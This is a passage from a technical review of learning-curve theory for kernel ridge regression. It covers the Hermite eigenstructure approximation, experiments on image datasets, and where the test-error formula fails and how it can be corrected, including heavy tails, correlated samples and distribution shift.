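Canatar and colleagues used a two-layer neural tangent kernel to tell 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, with 50 repetitions. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, but the target for 0s and 1s had more of its variance in the leading components. Because of this difference, which the eigenvalues alone don't show, the formula predicted that error would fall faster for 0s and 1s, and the experiment confirmed it.

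They also fitted a Gaussian kernel to MNIST and CIFAR-10 with nλ = 0.01 and 160 repetitions. Without added noise, the measured errors were close to the predicted curves on both datasets. With added label noise of σ² = 0.5, the formula also reproduced a peak in the error. At small n, the error varied considerably between training sets, and the formula predicted only the average.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed extended these tests in 2024. They fitted MNIST without a ridge penalty, using the neural tangent kernel of a five-layer network and Gaussian kernels of two widths. They varied the sample size n from 2 to 20,000, with 50 repetitions at each size, and estimated the eigenvalues and target coefficients from M = 25,000 images. The predicted curves agreed closely with the average errors. At n = 20,000, however, the factor 1 − n/M is 0.2, so the prediction should match the average error over those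 25,000 images but be far too low for other images.

Karkada and colleagues observed this loss of accuracy when they measured errors on fresh test images. Predictions from a 25,000×25,000 kernel matrix became worse as n approached 25,000.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed also cite numerical evidence from Loureiro and colleagues, who studied realistic feature maps, and from Simon and colleagues. The evidence in all these papers consists mainly of plots of measured errors against predicted curves, so it is less precise than the GCV correlations of Wei and colleagues.

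### Eigenfunctions from the input covariance

In 2025, Karkada and colleagues found a way to predict learning curves without a kernel matrix. They estimate the kernel's eigenvalues from the covariance of the raw inputs, and its eigenfunctions from polynomials in the principal components.

Let c_1, c_2, … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance, and let z_1, z_2, … be the principal components of an input, each rescaled to variance one. For an inner-product kernel k(x, x′) = h(x·x′), let q_m be the m-th derivative of h at zero. The approximation, which the paper calls the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, has one eigenfunction for each list of degrees m_1, m_2, … with total m:

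eigenfunction ≈ H_(m_1)(z_1)·H_(m_2)(z_2)···

eigenvalue ≈ q_m·c_1^(m_1)·c_2^(m_2)···

Here H_m is the Hermite polynomial of degree m, scaled so that H_m(z) has mean square one when z is a standard normal variable. The first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalues agree with the bounds that Wortsman and Loureiro proved.

The table shows this calculation for two input directions with variances 0.2 and 0.1 and the kernel exp(x·x′), for which every q_m equals 1. For Gaussian inputs, Mehler's formula, a classical identity, gives the exact eigenvalues in the last column.

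| Approximate eigenfunction | Eigenvalue formula | Approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q_0 | 1 | 1.027 |
| z_1 | q_1·c_1 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| z_2 | q_1·c_2 | 0.1 | 0.104 |
| (z_1² − 1)/√2 | q_2·c_1² | 0.04 | 0.0447 |
| z_1·z_2 | q_2·c_1·c_2 | 0.02 | 0.0216 |
| (z_2² − 1)/√2 | q_2·c_2² | 0.01 | 0.0105 |

The approximation is 3% to 11% too low here. If both variances were ten times smaller, all six errors would be about 0.1% or less. The formula also shows how the input covariance affects the order of learning. If c_2 were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the quadratic function of z_1 would have a larger eigenvalue than z_2, so the model would learn the quadratic function first.

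Hermite polynomials appear because the principal components of the features are nearly the powers of x, each made orthogonal to the lower ones. For a single input x with variance c and a Gaussian kernel of large width w, the features are nearly proportional to 1, x/w, x²/w² and so on, each much larger than the next. The first principal direction is nearly the constant function, and the second is nearly x. The third must include x² but be orthogonal to the constant, so it is proportional to x² − c. Continuing this way gives the polynomials that are orthogonal under the input distribution, which are Hermite polynomials for Gaussian inputs and Legendre polynomials for inputs spread uniformly over an interval.

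Many common kernels depend on the lengths of x and x′ as well as on their inner product. Karkada and colleagues replace such a kernel with the inner-product kernel that agrees with it on a sphere, whose radius r is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. For the Gaussian kernel this gives q_m = exp(−r²/w²)·w^(−2m).

The replacement needs more care for the Laplace kernel, because its coefficients q_m eventually grow faster than exponentially. The predicted eigenvalues fall with the degree at first but then rise without limit. Karkada and colleagues discard all polynomials above a cutoff degree, usually between 5 and 10, and still get good predictions.

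### Two theorems and three conditions

Karkada and colleagues proved two theorems for Gaussian inputs with any full-rank covariance. The first shows that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the Gaussian kernel converge to the approximate ones as the kernel's width w goes to infinity. The second covers inner-product kernels whose coefficients satisfy q_(m+1) ≤ ε·q_m for every m. Their eigenvalues and eigenfunctions converge to the approximate ones as ε goes to zero, with an error proportional to ε.

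The theorems are informative even though the kernel approaches a constant function in both limits, because they give the relative sizes of all the smaller eigenvalues. These sizes determine what the model learns once it has more than one sample.

Outside these limits, Karkada and colleagues identify three conditions and show by experiment that violating any of them usually spoils the approximation.

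- **The coefficients must fall quickly.** Each q_m has to be much larger than c_1·q_(m+1). For a Gaussian kernel, this means that the kernel must be wide compared with the data. On Gaussian data with c_1 ≈ 0.83, the approximation failed once the width fell to about 1.
- **Some kernels need many input directions.** The replacement on a sphere requires inputs of similar length. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of the squared length is 2/d_eff, where d_eff = (∑_j c_j)²/∑_j c_j² is the effective dimension. The Laplace kernel usually needed a d_eff of about 20. The Gaussian kernel worked even at low d_eff because it is smooth where x = x′.
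- **The inputs must be close enough to Gaussian.** The approximation became steadily worse from CIFAR-10 to SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then MNIST, and finally a table of mushroom characteristics. The principal components of the simpler datasets are visibly less Gaussian. Nobody has defined "close enough" precisely.

### Estimating the target coefficients

The formula also needs the v_i, which Karkada and colleagues estimated from 80,000 labelled samples and 30,000 Hermite polynomials. Ordinary linear regression of the labels on the polynomials worked poorly because it treats all polynomials alike, although real targets have most of their variance in the first few, and because any part of the target that the 30,000 polynomials can't represent acts as noise.

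Their second method projected the labels onto one polynomial at a time, subtracting each projection before moving to the next. This worked on Gaussian data, but on images the polynomials are not quite orthogonal, so the method counted some of the target's variance more than once. The predicted learning curves matched the measured ones at first but then diverged.

The method that worked makes the polynomials orthogonal on the samples, in order of increasing degree, and then projects the labels onto them. The remaining variance in the labels estimates the noise. This takes about as much computation as diagonalising a kernel matrix of similar size, since both scale as the cube of the size. But the coefficients do not depend on the kernel, so they can be computed once and reused for every kernel and ridge.

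Some bias remains because, even if the labels were pure noise, the projection would assign 37.5% (30,000/80,000) of their variance to the polynomials. The formula would then treat part of the noise as learnable. At n = 8,000 and with a small ridge penalty, this lowers the predicted numerator by up to 20% of σ².

### Predicted and measured learning curves

The main experiments used three image collections:

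- CIFAR-5m, more than five million artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10;
- SVHN, with over 600,000 images;
- ImageNet, reduced to 32×32 pixels.

Karkada and colleagues set nλ = 0.001 and repeated each measurement up to 50 times, each time with 5,000 new test images. Some targets were Hermite polynomials of the images, and others were real binary labels, such as vehicle versus animal or even versus odd digit.

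They first checked the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions against a kernel matrix. Individual eigenfunctions are arbitrary when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, so they compared groups within narrow ranges of eigenvalues. The groups matched well for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel on SVHN and a neural tangent kernel on ImageNet. Most differences among the smallest eigenvalues came from the finite size of the kernel matrix.

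The predicted learning curves then closely followed the measured ones for both kinds of target. On ImageNet, the theory also predicted how many samples a Laplace kernel needs to reduce the error on a given polynomial to half the target's variance, not just how that number scales. When Karkada and colleagues instead modelled the inputs as Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the predictions were clearly wrong, so the unequal variances are essential.

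These tests avoid the main weakness of the earlier ones, because the eigenvalues do not come from a kernel matrix on the same images and the test images are new. They still need far more labelled data than a small training set provides, so they do not test whether the formula can predict error from a few hundred labels.

The evidence also comes from settings chosen to suit the theory, so it does not show that the theory works for every kernel on raw images. For the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the input directions and scaled every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the Laplace predictions for real labels failed. For high-degree targets, they chose a wide Gaussian kernel because a narrower one agreed less well with the theory.

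No theorem covers any of these datasets. The prediction assumes that the inputs are roughly Gaussian, that an inner-product kernel can replace the original one, that the Hermite approximation holds away from its limits, and that the estimated coefficients are correct. The test error formula also assumes Gaussian universality and a large enough n. Gaussian universality is a separate assumption about the kernel's features, and Karkada and colleagues consider it weaker than the assumption about the inputs. They checked several steps separately, which makes it less likely that large errors cancelled, and they report that the test error formula is usually not the main source of error. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the formula as an established tool for predicting test error.

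### From kernels to trained networks

Canatar and colleagues also tested the formula on two-layer networks with 50,000 hidden units, trained on artificial 25-dimensional data. The networks' errors matched the formula's predictions up to a certain sample size, then deviated because the networks had finite width.

Karkada and colleagues also trained networks whose features change during training to learn Hermite polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images. The networks learned the polynomials in the order of their predicted eigenvalues, and the training time grew as the eigenvalue to the power −1/2. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore took about ten times as long to learn. With a fixed kernel, it would take a hundred times as long, because training time grows as the inverse of the eigenvalue. The networks received fresh samples at every step, so the experiment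 measured training speed and did not test the predicted error at a given n.

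## Where the formula fails and how it can be corrected

The formula works well on photographs, but in other problems it is wrong by a factor of five or even several thousand. This can happen because the error varies too much between training sets, the features have infinite variance, or the loss depends on more than the features' mean and covariance. The samples may also be correlated, or the test data may come from a different distribution than the training data.

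### Low-dimensional data with little or no ridge

*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) presents the solution to a small problem in which the formula predicts the wrong learning curve. The input is a single number x with density proportional to |x|^χ·exp(−x²), the target is the sign of x, and the labels have no noise. The model uses a Laplace kernel without a ridge. When χ is positive, few inputs lie near zero, much as few images lie halfway between two classes.

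With a wide kernel, the fit interpolates linearly between neighbouring samples. It is therefore correct everywhere except in the gap around zero, where it rises from −1 at the last negative sample to 1 at the first positive one. This gap contains about 1/n of all inputs, so the true error falls as 1/n for every χ. The formula predicts a faster fall, as n^(−1−χ/(χ+2)).

The formula fails here because it in effect predicts a sharper change of sign near zero than the samples can locate. The eigenvalues fall as i^(−2), so κ is of order n^(−2). With unlimited data and a ridge of κ, the fit would change sign over a distance of order κ^(1/(2+χ)), which is n^(−2/(2+χ)). The gap between real samples is of order n^(−1/(1+χ)), which is larger whenever χ > 0.

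For χ = 1 and a very wide kernel, the average error tends to π/(6n), or about 0.52/n, while the formula gives about 1.01·n^(−4/3). The average error is therefore about 5 times the prediction at 1,000 samples and about 50 times at a million. Because the error depends on only two samples, its standard deviation across training sets is about 86% of its mean, however large n is.

The eigenfunctions show the same problem. They all grow like |x|^(−χ/4) near zero, so a sample that lands there makes all of them large at once, which would not happen with independent Gaussian features.

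A large enough ridge makes the formula accurate again, because it widens the transition until many samples lie inside it. For inputs in d dimensions whose class depends on one coordinate, Tomasini and colleagues estimate that the formula holds when nλ is well above n^(−1/(d+χ)) and fails when it is well below. In their one-dimensional simulations, GCV broke down at the same point, so it cannot be used to detect the failure.

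The formula's predictions also improve in higher dimensions. The table gives the exponent with which the ridgeless error falls for χ = 1. Scaling arguments give the true exponents for d > 1, and simulations at d = 2 supported these arguments.

| Dimension d | True exponent, (1+χ)/(d+χ) | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

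For CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, the model described the measured errors well with d = 35 and χ = 1.5. These values give 0.0685 and 0.0686 for the two exponents. Without a ridge, fits to different training sets still disagreed strongly near the class boundary, but this hardly affects the predicted learning curve, which may partly explain why the formula works so well on images.

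The formula can fail more badly for other kernels. Misiakiewicz and Saeed, citing Misiakiewicz, remark that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not concentrate at any sample size. One example is Sollich and Halees's kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, when the inputs are not equally likely. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For a target of 1 or −1, the ridgeless error is again the total probability of the inputs missing from the training set. With 20 samples it averages 0.069, but the formula predicts 0.000013. As the sample size n grows, the mean error falls as about 1.44/n, but the standard deviation stays at about 72% of the mean, so the error does not concentrate.

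No correction based on the same inputs can fix this, because the formula is correct for Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues and target coefficients. Any formula that uses only those quantities predicts the same error for both problems, so it must be wrong for one of them.

### Features with infinite variance

If the features have infinite variance, the covariance Σ does not exist and the formula cannot be applied. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, October 2026) studies this case for independent features. The probability that a feature exceeds t in absolute value falls as t^(−θ), with a tail index θ between 0 and 2. The expected squared error on new data is infinite unless every weight is exactly right, so the paper analyzes the distribution of prediction errors instead.

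With Gaussian features, each sample contributes a tiny amount to each weight, and the contributions average out to a common κ. With heavy tails, a single extreme entry in the training data can determine one weight almost by itself. This happens for some features and not others, so the same fit has some accurate weights and some poor ones. The theory has to replace κ with a probability distribution, which Takanami and colleagues obtain by the replica method.

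With heavy-tailed features, the limiting error no longer matches the Gaussian case. It depends on the feature distribution only through the tail index θ and the constant in front of t^(−θ). Simulations of three heavy-tailed distributions with the same values of both gave nearly the same errors.

For ridge regression with Gaussian weights of variance τ² and the best penalty, the theory reduces to one equation. Let q be the average of |β̂_i − β_i|^θ over the weights. For θ = 1, where the features can follow a Cauchy distribution and the model divides them by p, the equation is

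q = (2√2·σ/π)·∫ exp[−σ²u²/τ² − (4n/(πp))·h·u] du, with h = ∫ exp[−v² − √2·q·v/σ] dv,

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. When n is much larger than p, this gives q ≈ 0.80·σp/n, which is also the median size of the prediction error, not counting noise in the test label.

With 100 samples per feature, the median error is therefore about 0.008σ, compared with 0.07σ for Gaussian features. But about 0.5% of predictions are off by more than σ, which would essentially never happen with Gaussian features. In general, the median error falls as (p/n)^(1/θ) instead of (p/n)^(1/2), while the probability of a large error falls only as p/n instead of exponentially. Extreme values in the training data make the weight estimates precise, but an extreme value in a test sample multiplies any error left in the corresponding weight.

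Heavy tails increase the test error more when they affect a whole sample at once, as in an extreme version of Louart's samples of two lengths. Takanami and colleagues find that, with the best penalty, the error is larger for such samples at every ratio n/p, because the informative large values fall in fewer directions. The difference disappears to leading order when n/p is large.

### Losses other than the squared error

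Assuming Gaussian universality is safer for ridge regression than for most other methods. Yaakoubi and colleagues showed this by fitting linear models with a mixture of squared and absolute error to independent features with two-peaked distributions, using n = 50 and p = 30. Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error when the loss was purely squared error, but not when it included some absolute error.

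Their explanation starts from the prediction on a new sample, which behaves like

x·μ + a·z,

where μ is the average fitted weight vector, z is an independent standard Gaussian and a measures how much the fitted weights fluctuate. The first term need not be Gaussian. The squared error depends only on its mean and variance, which Σ and the feature means determine, but other measures of error depend on its whole distribution. The analysis assumes concentrated features, so it does not rescue the low-dimensional examples, and it relies on a conjectured extension of Gordon's comparison inequality to non-Gaussian data.

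Ridge regression can have the same squared error on two feature distributions but predict the target's sign less accurately on one of them. Suppose the features are independent random signs, the target is one of them (x_1), there are twice as many features as training samples (p = 2n), and there is no noise or ridge penalty. The excess risk is 0.5, the same as for Gaussian features. The prediction is about 0.5·x_1 + 0.5·z, where z is approximately standard normal, so its sign is wrong for about 16% of new samples. With Gaussian features, it would be wrong for 25%.

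The failure that Wen and colleagues found for random features when n and N are of order d² has a similar cause. They consider targets that depend on a single direction u of a Gaussian input x. At this scale the model can learn quadratic functions, so its prediction contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, which is far from Gaussian. If the target is instead a random quadratic polynomial, the prediction is a sum of many small terms and is nearly Gaussian.

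Experiments with d = 50 paired each of two training losses (squared error and the hinge loss used for classification) with each of two measures of test error (squared error and misclassification rate). The Gaussian model was right in all four combinations for a random polynomial target, but for the single-direction target it was right only when the training loss and the test error were both squared error.

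The correction leaves u·x and its square unchanged and makes only the remaining features Gaussian. This "conditional Gaussian equivalent" model provably gives the correct limiting training and test errors for a broad class of losses, activations and targets.

### Correlated samples

Successive measurements in a time series resemble each other, so n of them carry less information than n independent samples. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2025), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, found that even fairly mild correlation between samples makes both the usual formula and GCV inaccurate. They derived replacements for Gaussian data of the form C^(1/2)ZΣ^(1/2), where the n×n matrix C holds these correlations.

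Let c_j be the eigenvalues of C, which average 1. The effective ridge κ is the one given earlier for data of this form. Next, find the κ̃ for which t1 = df1/n, where

t1 = (1/n)·∑_j c_j/(c_j + κ̃), t2 = (1/n)·∑_j (c_j/(c_j + κ̃))².

If the label noise has the same correlations as the samples, the test error on an independent new sample is

[∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²] / [1 − (df2/df1)·(t2/t1)].

For independent samples, t2 = t1² and the denominator is 1 − df2/n again.

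The ratio of training to test error changes too. In place of GCV, Atanasov and colleagues propose an estimator they call CorrGCV, which simplifies to

training error / [(1/n)·∑_j c_j·(κ̃/(c_j + κ̃))²].

As with ordinary GCV, df1 comes from the eigenvalues of the training kernel matrix, so the only additional input is C. One can often estimate C well for a stationary time series, where the correlation between two samples depends only on the time between them.

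To see the size of the effect, suppose the samples come in pairs with correlation ρ, such as two measurements of each patient, and we fit least squares with p = n/2. Half of the c_j are then 1 + ρ and half are 1 − ρ, so κ̃ = √(1 − ρ²). The test error is σ²·(1 + 1/κ̃), but GCV estimates it as 2κ̃σ². The table shows both in units of σ², along with a 1990 correction by Altman that accounts for correlated noise but not correlated features.

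| Correlation ρ | Test error = CorrGCV | Formula for independent samples | Ordinary GCV | Altman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 3.29 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 4.59 |

Correlated noise is easier to fit, so the training error and GCV both fall even as the test error rises. At ρ = 0.9, GCV even falls below σ², the lowest error any model could achieve on independent new samples. In simulations with strongly correlated time series, only CorrGCV found the best ridge penalty.

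CorrGCV requires the noise to have the same correlations as the samples. If the samples are correlated but the noise is uncorrelated, the training error is no longer proportional to the test error, and no estimator of this kind works without knowing σ². The test error can also be much larger. For a ridgeless fit with p > n, matched correlations have no effect on the test error, but uncorrelated noise multiplies the variance by the average of 1/c_j, which is 2.8 in the paired example with ρ = 0.8.

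The formula also assumes that the new sample is independent of the training data, which is often untrue in forecasting. If the correlation between samples decays as exp(−h/100) over h time steps, the test error five steps after the training period ends is only about a tenth of the error long afterward. This estimate uses an approximation that Atanasov and colleagues found accurate in simulations, and it assumes that the noise is correlated in the same way as the samples.

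For power-law spectra and the stationary correlations that have been studied, the test error with correlated samples falls with the same exponent as with independent samples, although the constant differs.

### A test distribution that differs from the training distribution

Suppose the test inputs have covariance Σ′ instead of Σ, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For independent training samples, the general result of Atanasov and colleagues reduces to

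excess risk ≈ κ²·βᵀ(Σ + κI)^(-1)Σ′(Σ + κI)^(-1)β + (E/n)·Tr[ΣΣ′(Σ + κI)^(-2)],

where E is the ordinary test error on the training distribution. The result is easier to read when Σ′ has the same eigenvectors as Σ, with eigenvalues s_i′. It then becomes

excess risk ≈ ∑_i (s_i′/s_i)·[(1 − L_i)²v_i² + L_i²·E/n].

The bracketed term is the coefficient error from the cavity method. The shift leaves the fitted model unchanged and only reweights its errors, so errors count more in directions that vary more at test time.

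In the earlier example with 10 large and 1,000 small eigenvalues, the excess risk on the training distribution is 0.059 with n = 100, no ridge, σ² = 0.25 and a target that has variance 1 and depends only on the large components. The excess risk rises to 0.29 if the small components have ten times their usual variance at test time, because the model has used them to fit some of the noise.

A shift in the input covariance between training and test data can also make the best ridge penalty negative. When the training covariance is the identity, the best penalty is always positive without a shift. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that with a shift it can be negative if p > n and the target lies in directions with high test variance.

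The earlier identity-covariance example had p = 2n, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Suppose that at test time the variance along β is 10, while the average variance over all directions stays at 1. The table shows the formula's results for three values of the ridge penalty.

| Ridge λ | Excess risk, training distribution | Excess risk, shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (best without a shift) | 0.64 | 4.33 |
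| 0 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| −0.12 (best with the shift) | 1.10 | 2.64 |

Any error along β now counts ten times as much, so it is better to shrink the weights less and accept more noise. GCV would select λ = 0.5 because it estimates the error on the training distribution.

Patil and colleagues also found that the best ridge stays positive under a shift in the input covariance if p < n, or if the weights are random with no preferred direction. If the target changes between training and testing, however, the best ridge can be negative even with p < n. For example, a negative ridge can help when the test-time weights are larger than the training ones, because it inflates the fitted weights. If the ridge is tuned for the shifted distribution and allowed to be negative, the limiting error still never rises as the number of samples per feature grows.

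### Failures and available corrections

| Assumption | What happens when it fails | Available correction |
|---|---|---|
| Test error nearly the same for every training set | Prediction can be far too low at small ridge; GCV can fail too | None in general; in the Laplace example, a ridge with nλ well above n^(−1/(d+χ)) |
| Features have finite variance | Σ does not exist and the expected squared error is infinite | Replica equations that use the tail index and tail constant |
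| Only the mean and covariance of the features matter | Squared error of ridge regression is still right for concentrated features, but other losses and error rates can be wrong | Include the non-Gaussian part of the prediction, as in the conditional Gaussian equivalent model |
| Samples are independent | Formula and GCV are both inaccurate; GCV can fall below σ² | New κ and denominator; CorrGCV if the noise has the same correlations |
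| Test inputs have the training covariance | Error changes, and the best ridge can become negative | Formula with Σ′, which must be known |
| Test target equals the training target | Best ridge can be negative even with p < n | Limiting risk derived by Patil and colleagues, which needs both targets |
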